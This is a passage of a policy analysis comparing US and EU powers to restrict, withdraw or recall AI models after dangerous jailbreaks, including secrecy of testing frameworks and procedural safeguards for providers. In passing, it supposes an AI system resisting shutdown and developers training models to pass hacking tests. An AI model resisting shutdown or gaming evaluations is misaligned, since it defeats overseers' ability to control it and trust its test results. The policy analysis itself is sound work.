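The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. The government would also hold sensitive details about many models, which would make its systems a target for hackers.

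It is unclear how voluntary the scheme is. The order states that its section on new models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval. But it leaves departments' existing legal powers intact, so Commerce could use export controls ten days later without contradicting it. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* predicts that taking part may become nearly mandatory, because companies that refuse risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. In July the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded companies outside the scheme that he had tools to limit their models, which supports that prediction.

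The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration then declined to produce key documents. It was still refusing as of early November.

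Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them. There is much less reason to hide the procedure, since attackers would gain little from knowing how long a review takes, who signs the decision or how a developer can object. A developer that cannot see these rules cannot tell whether an official's request goes beyond them, and may comply either way. Developers already in the scheme may have seen more than the public. If so, the secrecy most harms companies that have not yet joined.

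### Restriction and recall in the European Union

The European Union already has the power to remove models from its market. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

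Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 93 lets the Commission act where it finds a measure "necessary and appropriate". For measures to reduce a risk, the Commission must also have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The article does not repeat that condition for a restriction or recall, so its test for adding a safeguard is more specific than its test for removing the whole model. The EU's general principle of proportionality should stop the Commission from recalling a model when a safeguard would be enough, but a clearer text would make this limit easier to predict.

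The procedure gives a firm a better chance of complying narrowly. The Commission's AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer its own solution. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make it binding and close the matter. Anthropic could have used such a process to offer a stricter classifier while Fable 5 stayed online.

The AI Act also borrows protections for providers from the EU's rules on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but then it must hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This lets officials respond to a dangerous jailbreak the same evening without postponing the provider's hearing indefinitely. The provider can also challenge a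 binding decision in the EU's courts, although the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

A European restriction would also be easier to separate from the rest of a company's business than the June order was. The power concerns the EU market, so a company could block internet addresses in the EU and keep serving other countries, much as OpenAI did when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy. But if people have already downloaded a model's weights, the provider can stop distributing the model but can't get those copies back.

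### The same questions for each power

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger defined? | In detail, but some incidents need no minimum harm | Only by a classified threshold | Loosely for a recall |
| Must officials give reasons? | To Congress, with no deadline | Not in the published order | Yes, to the provider |
| May the firm comply narrowly? | Yes, if a narrow measure is proportionate | Taking part is formally optional | Yes, and it can offer its own solution |
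| Are defenders exempt? | No | No, but chosen partners can get early access | No |
| When does the restriction end? | No fixed date | Early access lasts up to 30 days | No fixed date |
| Who reviews it? | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | The published order names nobody | The Commission, then EU courts |

The lack of exemptions for defenders is easier to justify when a system is resisting shutdown, since letting a hospital's security team keep using it could be dangerous. If the danger comes from outsiders using a jailbreak, vetted defenders could keep access at much less risk. Executive Order 14409 goes some way towards supporting such access by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But this helps with access in normal times, and the order doesn't guarantee that they would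 keep a model during an emergency.

Neither American measure is suited to a serious jailbreak that nobody has yet used in an attack. The Kill Switch bill requires an incident first, and the executive order deals with models before release. Commerce would therefore still have a reason to use export controls next time, with the same difficulty over users' nationality.

Congress could fill this gap by letting the homeland security secretary issue an order when there is credible evidence of a jailbreak that rates as severe on a published scale. The order could last seven days, and the secretary could renew it only with written reasons and new test results. The company would receive the evidence in confidence on the first day, and it could keep serving vetted defenders unless officials had a specific reason to cut off their access too.

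With the invented costs used earlier, a mistaken seven-day shutdown would cost lawful users $70 million, compared with $180 million for an 18-day shutdown. But a wider trigger would let officials intervene more often, and ten mistaken seven-day orders would do more harm than one mistaken 18-day order. Congress would also have to stop Commerce from using export controls for the same purpose, or officials could avoid the expiry date by sending another "is informed" letter.
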